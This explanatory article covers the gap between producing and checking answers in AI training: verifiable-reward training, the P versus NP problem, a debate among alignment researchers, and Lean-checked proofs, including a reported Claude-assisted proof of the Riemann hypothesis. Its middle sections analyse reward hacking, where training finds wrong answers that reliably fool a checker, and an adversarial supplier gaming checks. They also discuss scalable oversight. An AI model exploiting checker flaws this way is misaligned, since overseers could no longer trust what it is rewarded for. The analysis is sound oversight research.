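# Checking answers that people could not produce, as a way to train AI beyond human ability

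## The claim that checking is easier than producing, and the case against it

Many tasks take much more work to do than to check. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, but confirming that a finished grid obeys the rules takes a minute. Artificial intelligence researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap. (In work on language models, the term also refers to the measured gain from letting a model filter its own answers.) Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use this gap in training. The model produces many answers to a problem, a checker picks out the acceptable ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like them. The checker may be a person, a program, another model, a laboratory experiment or, for a forecast, the passage of time.

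A checker that recognises a correct answer no person could have written is enough, at least in principle, to train a system beyond human ability. Researchers disagree about how much useful work has such a checker. Some think checking is easier than producing in nearly every field. Others think it is much easier mainly in puzzles, games and code that comes with tests, where people have looked for the difference.

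### From imitation to reward

A language model is first trained to imitate text that people wrote. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the person used. Averaged over enough text, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people write each continuation. If 70% of the people who write about a question get it wrong, the best possible imitator also gets it wrong 70% of the time, and a model that always answered correctly would have a higher average penalty.

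A model trained to imitate human text isn't limited to the level of the average person. It is trained on more text than anyone could read, and a user who samples many answers and takes the most frequent one cancels out many individual mistakes. But imitation keeps the probability of an answer near zero if nobody in the training text would have given it. To raise that probability, the developer needs a different training signal, meaning the information used in training to determine which outputs to make more likely.

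The board game Go was an early example of training on results instead of only on human examples. A program can quickly determine who won by counting stones and surrounded points on the 19 × 19 board, which doesn't require knowing how to play well. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves of strong human players and then played against itself, with the result of the game as its reward. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that, by its own estimate, a human would have had about a one in ten thousand chance of playing. A year later DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone and did not imitate human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network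 on human games, which played worse than AlphaGo Zero even though it was better at predicting professional players' moves.

The rules of Go thus supply a superhuman training signal: one that correctly rewards answers better than any its human supervisors could produce. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) carries the idea over to language models. A common version runs like this:

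1. The developer gathers problems that each come with an automatic check, such as the known final answer to a competition problem, or a set of tests that a program must pass.
2. The model writes a batch of answers to one problem, say 16. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. The check gives each answer a 1 or a 0.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's own reward. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer scores +0.75 and each failing answer −0.25.
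5. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the answers with positive scores become more probable and the others less.
6. The developer repeats all this over many thousands of problems.

No step requires a person to write a solution, so the model can use any reasoning that leads to a passing answer. But if all 16 answers fail, every score in step 4 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds with probability p needs about 1/p attempts for each success, which is practical when p is one in ten but not when it is one in a trillion. Training also reinforces any wrong answer that passes the check, exactly as it would a right one.

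### P, NP and the sudoku

The belief that checking is easier than finding has a formal counterpart in computer science, the P versus NP problem. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) also explains this problem with a sudoku. To check a completed grid, a program confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9 once, which takes 243 readings of a cell. To fill a grid with 51 blanks by brute force, it would have 9⁵¹ combinations to try, roughly 5 × 10⁴⁸.

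Good solvers rule out nearly all of these candidates without trying them, and a laptop solves a newspaper sudoku instantly, so complexity theorists ask how the work grows with the size of the grid. Checking a completed n × n grid takes 3n² readings. No known method solves every n × n puzzle in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, which means that its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the problem is whether a grid can be completed, the certificate is a completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP. If P ≠ NP, some problems in NP have no algorithm that solves every case quickly, even though an algorithm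 can check any proposed solution quickly.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has published an accepted proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), Michael Sipser, who spent years on the problem, compared trying to prove it to walking into a wilderness. Basu and Sabin quote the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in November 2026 that he now feels a proof is not far off.

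One reason for the change is that in October 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT (deciding whether some setting of many on-off switches satisfies a long list of conditions) takes time exponential in the number of switches. A faster algorithm of this kind is subexponential but not polynomial, so it would not make P equal NP. The function 2^√n illustrates the difference, though the announced algorithms have other bounds: it grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ, but at n = 10,000 it is already about 10³⁰, against 10²⁰ for n⁵. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Anthropic announced a disproof on the same day, and that the two researchers who first proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. The episode is also an example of quick checking. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA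 refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI dates the proof to 16 October and says that Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step of a proof, confirmed it the next day, although the specialists' review takes longer.

P ≠ NP supports the claim about AI training less than people tend to assume. NP contains, by definition, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, but even there only the yes answers have to be easy to check. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could confirm the length by adding up the legs, but proving that no shorter trip existed was much harder. By June researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, and they closed the remaining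 gap of 69 units only in May 2004. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. Many things a buyer wants to know are also claims that something doesn't exist, such as that a program has no security hole or that a drug has no serious side effect.

P ≠ NP also weakens the optimist's case, though this gets less attention. If some answers are easy to check but hard to find, even a perfect checker does not help a model find them. Encryption depends on such answers. A program can test a guessed 128-bit key almost instantly, but only one key in about 3 × 10³⁸ is right, and a wrong guess doesn't show how to make a better one. A developer who ran RLVR on that problem would see only zero rewards. Basu and Sabin add that there has been no public demonstration of an AI breaking widely used modern encryption.

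### Why the gap might be broad

The case for a broad gap therefore rests mostly on ordinary experience rather than complexity theory. Jan Leike, who led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that evaluation is easier than generation for most tasks, though not all. Besides formal problems in NP, he gave several everyday examples. Spectators who could never play a sport at a high level can tell who is winning. Shoppers compare phones that they could not begin to build. Companies could not afford to employ people if judging an employee's work took as much effort as doing it. Reviewers spend hours on a scientific paper that took months to produce. Leike concluded that people should put their own effort into judging what AI systems produce, including research on alignment. That use of AI drew a separate dispute.

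Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models from human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, has made the same claim in stronger terms. Asked for examples from different fields, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. He also said that confirming that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena is far easier than inventing the theory, that running experiments on a quantum computer to see whether it works is much easier than building one, and that judging finished software is easier than writing it. He thought the same was true in philosophy and in speculation about the future, though he granted that the evidence there was less objective.

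Christiano attached conditions to his examples. The software is easier to judge if the buyer can use it, gets clear explanations of what the programmers did and why, and has them write good tests. A machine-learning paper usually does not contain enough information to judge it by, so the reader needs the code or an independent replication. In both cases, checking is easier partly because the producer or a third party has done some of the work for the checker.

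Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, builds that observation into a claim about AI training. People can create a gap where there was little of one. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once somebody has prepared the answer key, and a program that is tedious to read becomes quick to check once somebody has written thorough tests. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Verifiability, in his sense, has five conditions:

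- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and does more than pass or fail them.

Wei's evidence is that most of the benchmarks AI researchers have proposed were easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence somewhat, because although AI tends to solve the checkable tasks, there are few uncheckable ones to compare them with. Wei also gives no measurement to support the word "proportional".

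The fifth condition matters more than Wei allows. He says that a pass-or-fail check can still yield a graded reward if the developer averages over many examples. That is true when some attempts pass, but when none do, as with the encryption key, the average is zero. He could answer that such a task is not "possible to solve" in the sense he means, but then nobody can apply the law to an unsolved problem without first knowing whether a solution is within reach.

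Wei acknowledges that checking is not always easier than producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

### Why it might be narrow

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, illustrated the objection with an example from the theory of computation. It is easy to write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Wentworth concluded that people who cite P versus NP have shown only that checking is easier than finding among problems whose solutions are easy to check.

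This argument is logically right, but it is not obvious how much it matters in practice. The difficulty lies in judging arbitrary programs, while a customer has to judge only the one on offer. The customer can also require the producer to hand over its working, which can make checking much easier. For example, a producer can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. A customer given only the number may have to factor it to check it, which can be beyond any computer. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check is easy.

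Christiano replied, roughly, that a checker never has to decide the hard cases, because it can reject them all and accept only answers that are plainly good. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches. Confirming the height would take special instruments and perhaps a more exact definition of height, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who orders a program that halts can send back one that halts only if arithmetic contains a contradiction.

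Wentworth replied that this works only if the supplier is honest. The halting problem is hard because the check has to work on every possible input, including one designed to defeat it. An adversarial supplier would search for a case that looks clearly good but isn't, rather than deliver borderline ones, and a customer who was fooled would see no reason to return anything. Wentworth made the same argument against Christiano's everyday examples. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. Catching fraud takes less effort than committing it only if some fraud is allowed to go undetected. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

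This problem can affect AI training even if nothing in the model resembles an intention to deceive. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) generates many answers and reinforces the ones that pass the check. If some kind of wrong answer reliably passes, training will tend to find it and produce more of it.

Christiano accepted part of Wentworth's argument but thought it a weaker objection than Wentworth did. He argued that a decent chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work, and that the checker can have help. Finding a hole in a large program is very hard, but confirming it is usually easy once someone points it out, if necessary by using it to break in. One AI system can therefore search for flaws in another's work while people judge only the flaws it reports. As evidence, he cited a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does harm.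 In the entries he had looked at, a layperson could quickly see the trick once someone had pointed it out.

Wentworth did not find that reassuring, because flaws that are hard to explain are also the least likely to turn up as examples. Christiano answered that the question is one of degree, and that people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. Christiano's position seems better, because it makes the disagreement measurable. But a search for flaws can only show that an answer is wrong. A developer can fix each reported flaw and ask again until the searcher finds nothing more, but how much confidence that justifies depends on how good the searcher was.

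Wentworth's second argument, which does not rely on an adversary or computability theory, is that buyers miss flaws they do not know to look for. Over the years, his neck had often become sore at a desk, and he only worked out some time later that the chair, desk and screen together held his head at a bad angle. Nothing about the chair had looked wrong. He argued that the hard part in most fields is knowing which questions to ask, and that a person who knows this is already most of the way to being an expert.

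Others replied that anyone can tell whether a chair holds a sitter, which is what a chair is mainly for, and that people are surrounded by good products they could not make. A checker tests an answer against a specification, the statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. Both sides can be right about the chair, because buyers can usually write down the main requirement and test it, but whatever they leave out goes unchecked. Wei's own example of a large gap between producing and checking is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build and which any layperson can quickly see is working. The layperson can see that the pictures load but not whether the site stores passwords safely, so "it looks fine to a visitor" is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted.

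### How pure a check has to be

Part of the disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that it lets through. Of all the answers, pt are right and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. So the share of accepted answers that are right is

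pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers (t = 0.95) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). If the model gets a problem right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are right. If it gets a problem right once in a hundred tries, then 100 out of 10,000 answers are right. The checker accepts 95 of those and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted answers are right. At one success in a thousand tries, that share falls to 1.9%.

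The table keeps t at 0.95 and varies the false acceptance rate.

| Share of produced answers that are right (p) | f = 1 in 20 | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 49% | 95% |

On harder problems, a checker has to accept fewer wrong answers to be useful. This is a problem for training AI past human ability, because a model is likely to succeed only rarely at first on problems that people can't solve. A checker that was good enough for school mathematics can be nearly useless on those problems, even if its error rate stays the same.

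Christiano's advice to reject borderline cases fits the formula, because for a given p, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on the ratio of t to f. A strict checker rejects more good answers, which lowers t and uses more computing time, but the share still rises if f falls by a larger proportion. If f is zero, every accepted answer is right, however low t is. Requiring answers to pass two independent 95% checks instead of one also raises the share, from 16% to 78% at p = 0.01. This gain depends on the checks being independent, since two checkers that miss the same flaws are little better than one.

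A low share of right answers does not by itself ruin training. If the checker errs at random, the average reward is pt + (1 − p)f, which rises with p at a rate of t − f. As long as t is larger than f, training still pushes towards right answers on average, but more slowly and with more noise. Systematic errors are much worse. A false acceptance rate of one in twenty could mean that every wrong answer has a 5% chance of being accepted, or that one wrong answer in twenty uses a trick that always works. The developer's initial measurement would look the same in either case. During training, the trick earns a reward of 1 and a right answer earns 0.95 on average, so the model uses the trick more often and f rises. Wentworth's adversary affects the formula in this way because f depends on which wrong answers the model has learned to give, as well as on the checker.

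### What hangs on the dispute

Scalable oversight is research on helping people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge on their own, for instance by having one model criticise another's answers. It takes money and skilled labour, and developers will pay for it more readily if they need it to make a better product.

If checking is easier than producing across most valuable kinds of work, developers have little commercial reason to fund oversight research. They could train AI systems past human level in that work using checkers that already exist or that ordinary engineering could build, so oversight research would have to be funded for the sake of safety. If checking is easier only in a narrow range of work, a developer who wants a system that gives better legal or strategic advice than any human expert has no reliable way to reward the better advice, and so has a commercial reason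 to fund research on how to judge it. Wei expects something in between, a "jagged edge" with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks. However, skill that a model gains on checkable problems may carry over to problems nobody can check, in which case developers would make a lot of progress even if the range is narrow.

General argument does not get much further than this, since the answer plausibly differs between a mathematical proof, a bridge and an election forecast. For any one kind of work, it turns on four questions:

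- What does the check cost, compared with producing the answer?
- How often does it accept a wrong answer?
- Does it test what people want, or a stand-in for it?
- Has it taken a system past human ability?

Go easily passes all four. Counting the board takes almost no work, a lost game doesn't count as a win, players want to win, and the programs have been stronger than every human player for years.

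## Formal proofs checked by a small program

Mathematical proofs come close to Go once someone writes them in a formal language. Every step then has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program can apply the rules without understanding the subject. Mathematicians wanted such a check long before AI systems could write proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees reviewed the proof for four years and said they were only 99% sure of it. Hales decided that a computer had to check it. He announced the project in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014.

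Much of this work now happens in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2015. Its users have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can use.

### How Lean checks a proof

This complete Lean proof shows that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true as well:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two arbitrary statements p and q, and supposes that h is a proof of "p and q". The claim, "q and p", comes after the last single colon. The second line is the proof, in which `h.right` extracts a proof of q from h and `h.left` extracts a proof of p. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof that both statements hold, keeping their order. The kernel, the small program at the centre of Lean, works out that the second line proves "q and p", compares this with the claim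 and accepts the proof. `And.intro h.left h.right` would instead prove "p and q", so Lean would reject it.

People rarely write out a long proof in this much detail. They use shorthand, such as a command to simplify an expression, and the elaborator, a part of Lean much larger than the kernel, expands it into elementary steps. The kernel checks only the expanded version. If the elaborator makes a mistake, or an AI system makes one in the shorthand, a working kernel will still reject any invalid proof that results. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

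The kernel only checks the proof it is given, so its running time depends on the proof's length and the calculations inside it, not on how hard the proof was to find. The author must first write out the steps that an ordinary paper leaves to the reader, which is what Hales spent his eleven years doing. AI systems have started to take over this work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in a 129-page paper in 1995.

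Nobody has measured how often the kernel accepts a wrong proof. The reasons to think the rate is close to zero are that the kernel is small and that different software can recheck a proof. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. However, all the versions implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic could get past every one. To address this, two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is free of contradictions.

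A kernel bug that lets wrong proofs pass would be dangerous in training, because a proof that exploits it would pass every time and reinforcement learning would make such proofs more common. A developer who trains against one kernel therefore has good reason to check accepted proofs with a second one. But if no wrong proof passes, an accepted proof is valid even when the model succeeds only once in a million attempts.

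A rejection shows only that this particular proof fails, and the claim may still be true. To show that the claim is false, someone has to prove its negation.

### AlphaProof and training on the check

DeepMind used Lean's check as a training signal in AlphaProof, a system it described in *Nature* in November 2025. Too few problems were available in Lean at first, because mathematicians have written most of theirs in ordinary language. DeepMind therefore trained its Gemini model to translate these problems into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. This produced millions of formal statements for AlphaProof to train on.

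Mistakes in autoformalisation don't train AlphaProof to reason incorrectly. If Gemini drops a condition from a problem and makes a true statement false, AlphaProof can still earn a deserved reward by refuting it, because it tries to refute statements as well as prove them. If the altered statement is trivial, the mistake wastes effort. Mistakes matter more to a mathematician who wants an answer to the original problem, because even a correct proof of the altered statement doesn't provide one.

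AlphaProof searches for proofs. A neural network suggests possible next steps, Lean applies each one and returns what remains to be proved, and the system spends more time on the branches that look promising. When a branch ends in a proof that Lean accepts, training makes the network more likely to suggest the steps on that branch. The next round of search uses the improved network and can solve harder problems. DeepMind had used the same cycle for Go, training on wins instead of accepted proofs.

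When every branch of its search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof has no reward to learn from, so it makes up variants of the problem. Monitor's *DeepMind razvil umetno inteligenco, ki izvaja matematične dokaze* describes some variants as simpler than the original, some as more general and some as similar. The system tries to prove or refute them, trains on its successes to adapt its network to the original problem, and then tries that problem again. Lean checks proofs of the variants as reliably as proofs of the original.

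DeepMind tested the system on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Its score would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold in a contest marked out of 42. Monitor credits AlphaProof alone, but a second DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved three of the other five, including the hardest problem in the contest. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. AI systems have since gone far beyond this. AlphaProof matters here because DeepMind published how it was trained. Rewards from Lean took it to the level of very strong students, on problems for which it had no model solutions to copy.

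### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The check itself faced a much harder test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. It is zero at the negative even numbers, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of those zeros determine how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from a smooth estimate, and many results in number theory depend on the hypothesis being true.

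Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that serious work on the proof began on 6 October and that the breakthrough came on 15 November. Anthropic had tried to solve the problem with Claude earlier in the year. That attempt failed, but Anthropic reports that it produced a smaller new result about the zeta function.

Alpöge chose the general approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting but uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute for that technique, and Claude worked out crucial details. Alpöge said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He added in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, that his description of them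 might make no sense, and that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

He published a four-page note and the code, but no ordinary proof. The code runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the attempts to check it. The table shows results from that work, as reported by Head Topics and Xataka, and a compilation time from IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

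| Program | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors; about 21 hours on a powerful rented server |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | Check the exported proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds, with 80 threads running in parallel |
| con-leche | Check the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Check the files one by one | Accepted all; five first hit a limit on computing steps and passed once Sutherland raised it |
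| comparator and con-leche's comparison mode | Compare the theorems proved with the intended statements | All five main theorems matched |

A mathematician and a leading AI model took about six weeks to find the argument. Once the code has been compiled and exported, a checker can confirm it in minutes. With compilation included, the check took less than a day.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. They certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They followed four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on his blog on 12 November, before anyone outside the project had seen the code:

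- the formal statement is the right one;
- the code compiles;
- the code proves exactly that statement;
- the proof does not exploit a flaw in Lean.

The last criterion covers hostile code as well as bugs in the kernel. Lean is a full programming language, so a file can run other code while it compiles, and that code could in principle interfere with the check. The communities therefore ran the independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof, which contains only logical steps and cannot run code. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export file.

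The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland was still running the complete export through that kernel the next day, 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files had passed a replay in Lean's kernel, so the unfinished run may have been a second pass over the same material. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result, because nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the whole proof. Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at approximately zero.

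Most of the code's length turned out to be avoidable. IT之家 reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code, while the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried to trim the code by deleting whatever the main theorems didn't use. They could remove only about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions, again with Claude's help. They had expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that cut across the original files, and then restructured the result. They also replaced some parts with new arguments. The compact version has about 76,000 lines, or about 113,000 with comments and blank lines. If Mathlib is already compiled, an ordinary 12-core computer can build this version in one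 or two hours. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The kernel could recheck the whole proof after each change. Without this check, it would be reckless to rewrite a proof on this scale when nobody fully understood it, because any change might break it unnoticed.

### What the kernel leaves to people

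The kernel establishes that a theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the definitions and axioms it uses. It can't establish that the theorem is the one people had in mind. The American Institute of Mathematics keeps a list of open problems in Lean in which the entire statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line:

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. The meaning of the rest depends on Mathlib's definition of `RiemannHypothesis`, which is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

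Even a definition this short could contain an error that is easy to miss. It has to exclude 1, where the zeta function has no value, because a function in Lean must return something for every input and Mathlib therefore assigns a value there. Lean also rounds down when dividing whole numbers, so 1/2 equals 0 if 1 and 2 are treated as whole numbers. Here Lean treats 1/2 as a real number because it is compared with the real part of s, but the symbols look the same in both cases. A reader also has to check the definition of `riemannZeta` to confirm that it is Riemann's function.

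In this case people had done that work early. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. The volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and the comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Sutherland also tested the definition by trying to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, since a subtly wrong definition would probably not have the right consequences.

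Few problems will have a specification that good. When an AI system proves a new theorem, it often has to write the formal statement as well, along with definitions that nobody has used before. People then have to read all of these skeptically, which Loeffler and Stoll's work spared them from doing here, and a faster kernel doesn't speed up that reading. A written proof and its Lean code can also differ, as happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

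The name of a result can mislead too. Alpöge's library also proves what he calls the generalised Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk explains that this covers the Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not the wider classes of functions that mathematicians sometimes include under the name.

The axioms are easier to check, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. A file that declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom would compile without an error, and so would any proof built on it, but the axiom would appear in the list for that proof. A forgotten `sorry` shows up there too. The five main theorems of Alpöge's library depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements that imply each other as equal, the second lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects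 as equal when it groups them together.

On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code builds but assumes three additional axioms, each meant to stand for a theorem from the literature. The kernel's check is conditional on these axioms until somebody confirms that they match the theorems exactly.

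### A proof that nobody understands

Many mathematicians think a checked proof is worth much less if nobody understands it. For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted but people couldn't follow. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the answers. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not regard 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of unreadable Lean as a proof for his own purposes. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said he does mathematics to understand. De Moura was more enthusiastic. He thought a proof that several kernels accept would be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, and that researchers could then analyse it piece by piece.

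Some reactions to the real proof were sharper. In a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

The critics have a strong point about this particular theorem. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they hoped a proof would give them new ideas more than reassurance. But the bare certificate still has some value, because it also establishes the results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis.

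Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished a proof that is badly explained from one so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. Alpöge's proof now looks like the first kind. He has acknowledged that the original code contains a lot of junk, and that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. Rubinstein has outlined the central argument in 15 steps and published an incomplete draft account of 265 pages. There are also two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and by 1 December no independent person had reviewed them in full.

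Checking a proof can also help people work towards understanding it. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to verify a theorem he still had small doubts about. According to Lean FRO (2026), from the non-profit that develops Lean, Johan Commelin's team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it.

Training can use a proof that nobody understands, because the kernel ensures that valid proofs get a higher reward than invalid ones.

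If a model is rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts, a proof padded with millions of useless lines gets the same reward as an elegant one, so training doesn't favor clarity. A developer could penalize length, which is easy to measure, but length is a poor proxy for clarity. Sernau's team released compact and readable versions of a proof, and the readable one is about four times as long. Lean can't judge explanations, so training a model to give good ones would require a checker that can.

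The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, also requires more than a proof that passes a kernel's check. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. By early December the institute had moved it to "Active problems", according to Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. The move does not award the prize or mean that the institute has ruled the problem solved. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

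### Confirming a result and training on one

The proof is strong evidence that a check can confirm a result its users could not have produced. The volunteers who certified it could not have found it, and most of them probably could not have explained it. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, proved in his lifetime. OpenAI announced a proof of that version on 6 October. Keating calls the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

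It is less clear that no human could have produced the proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, news also emerged of a rival draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Understanding AI reports that the draft is 900 pages long and that mathematicians are still working through it. It is unfinished, but Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps. If the draft is correct, a person could prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and Claude's advantage was speed. Claude also had Alpöge to guide it. The kernel would check Masullo's argument in the same way if someone wrote it in Lean.

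It is unclear whether such checks produced Claude's ability. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version of Claude, and Alpöge's note describes a research collaboration, not a training method. Anthropic may have rewarded the model for proofs that Lean accepted, or it may have trained the model mainly on other checkable work, such as programs and problems with known answers, with the skill carrying over to proofs. Claude can also benefit from Lean without being trained on it, by trying a step, reading the error message and trying again.

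An AI may not need special training in theorem proving to write proofs in Lean. In *Lean*, a talk from March, de Moura (2026) described a general-purpose AI without such training that rewrote a widely used data-compression library in Lean. It then proved that compressing data and decompressing it returns the original.

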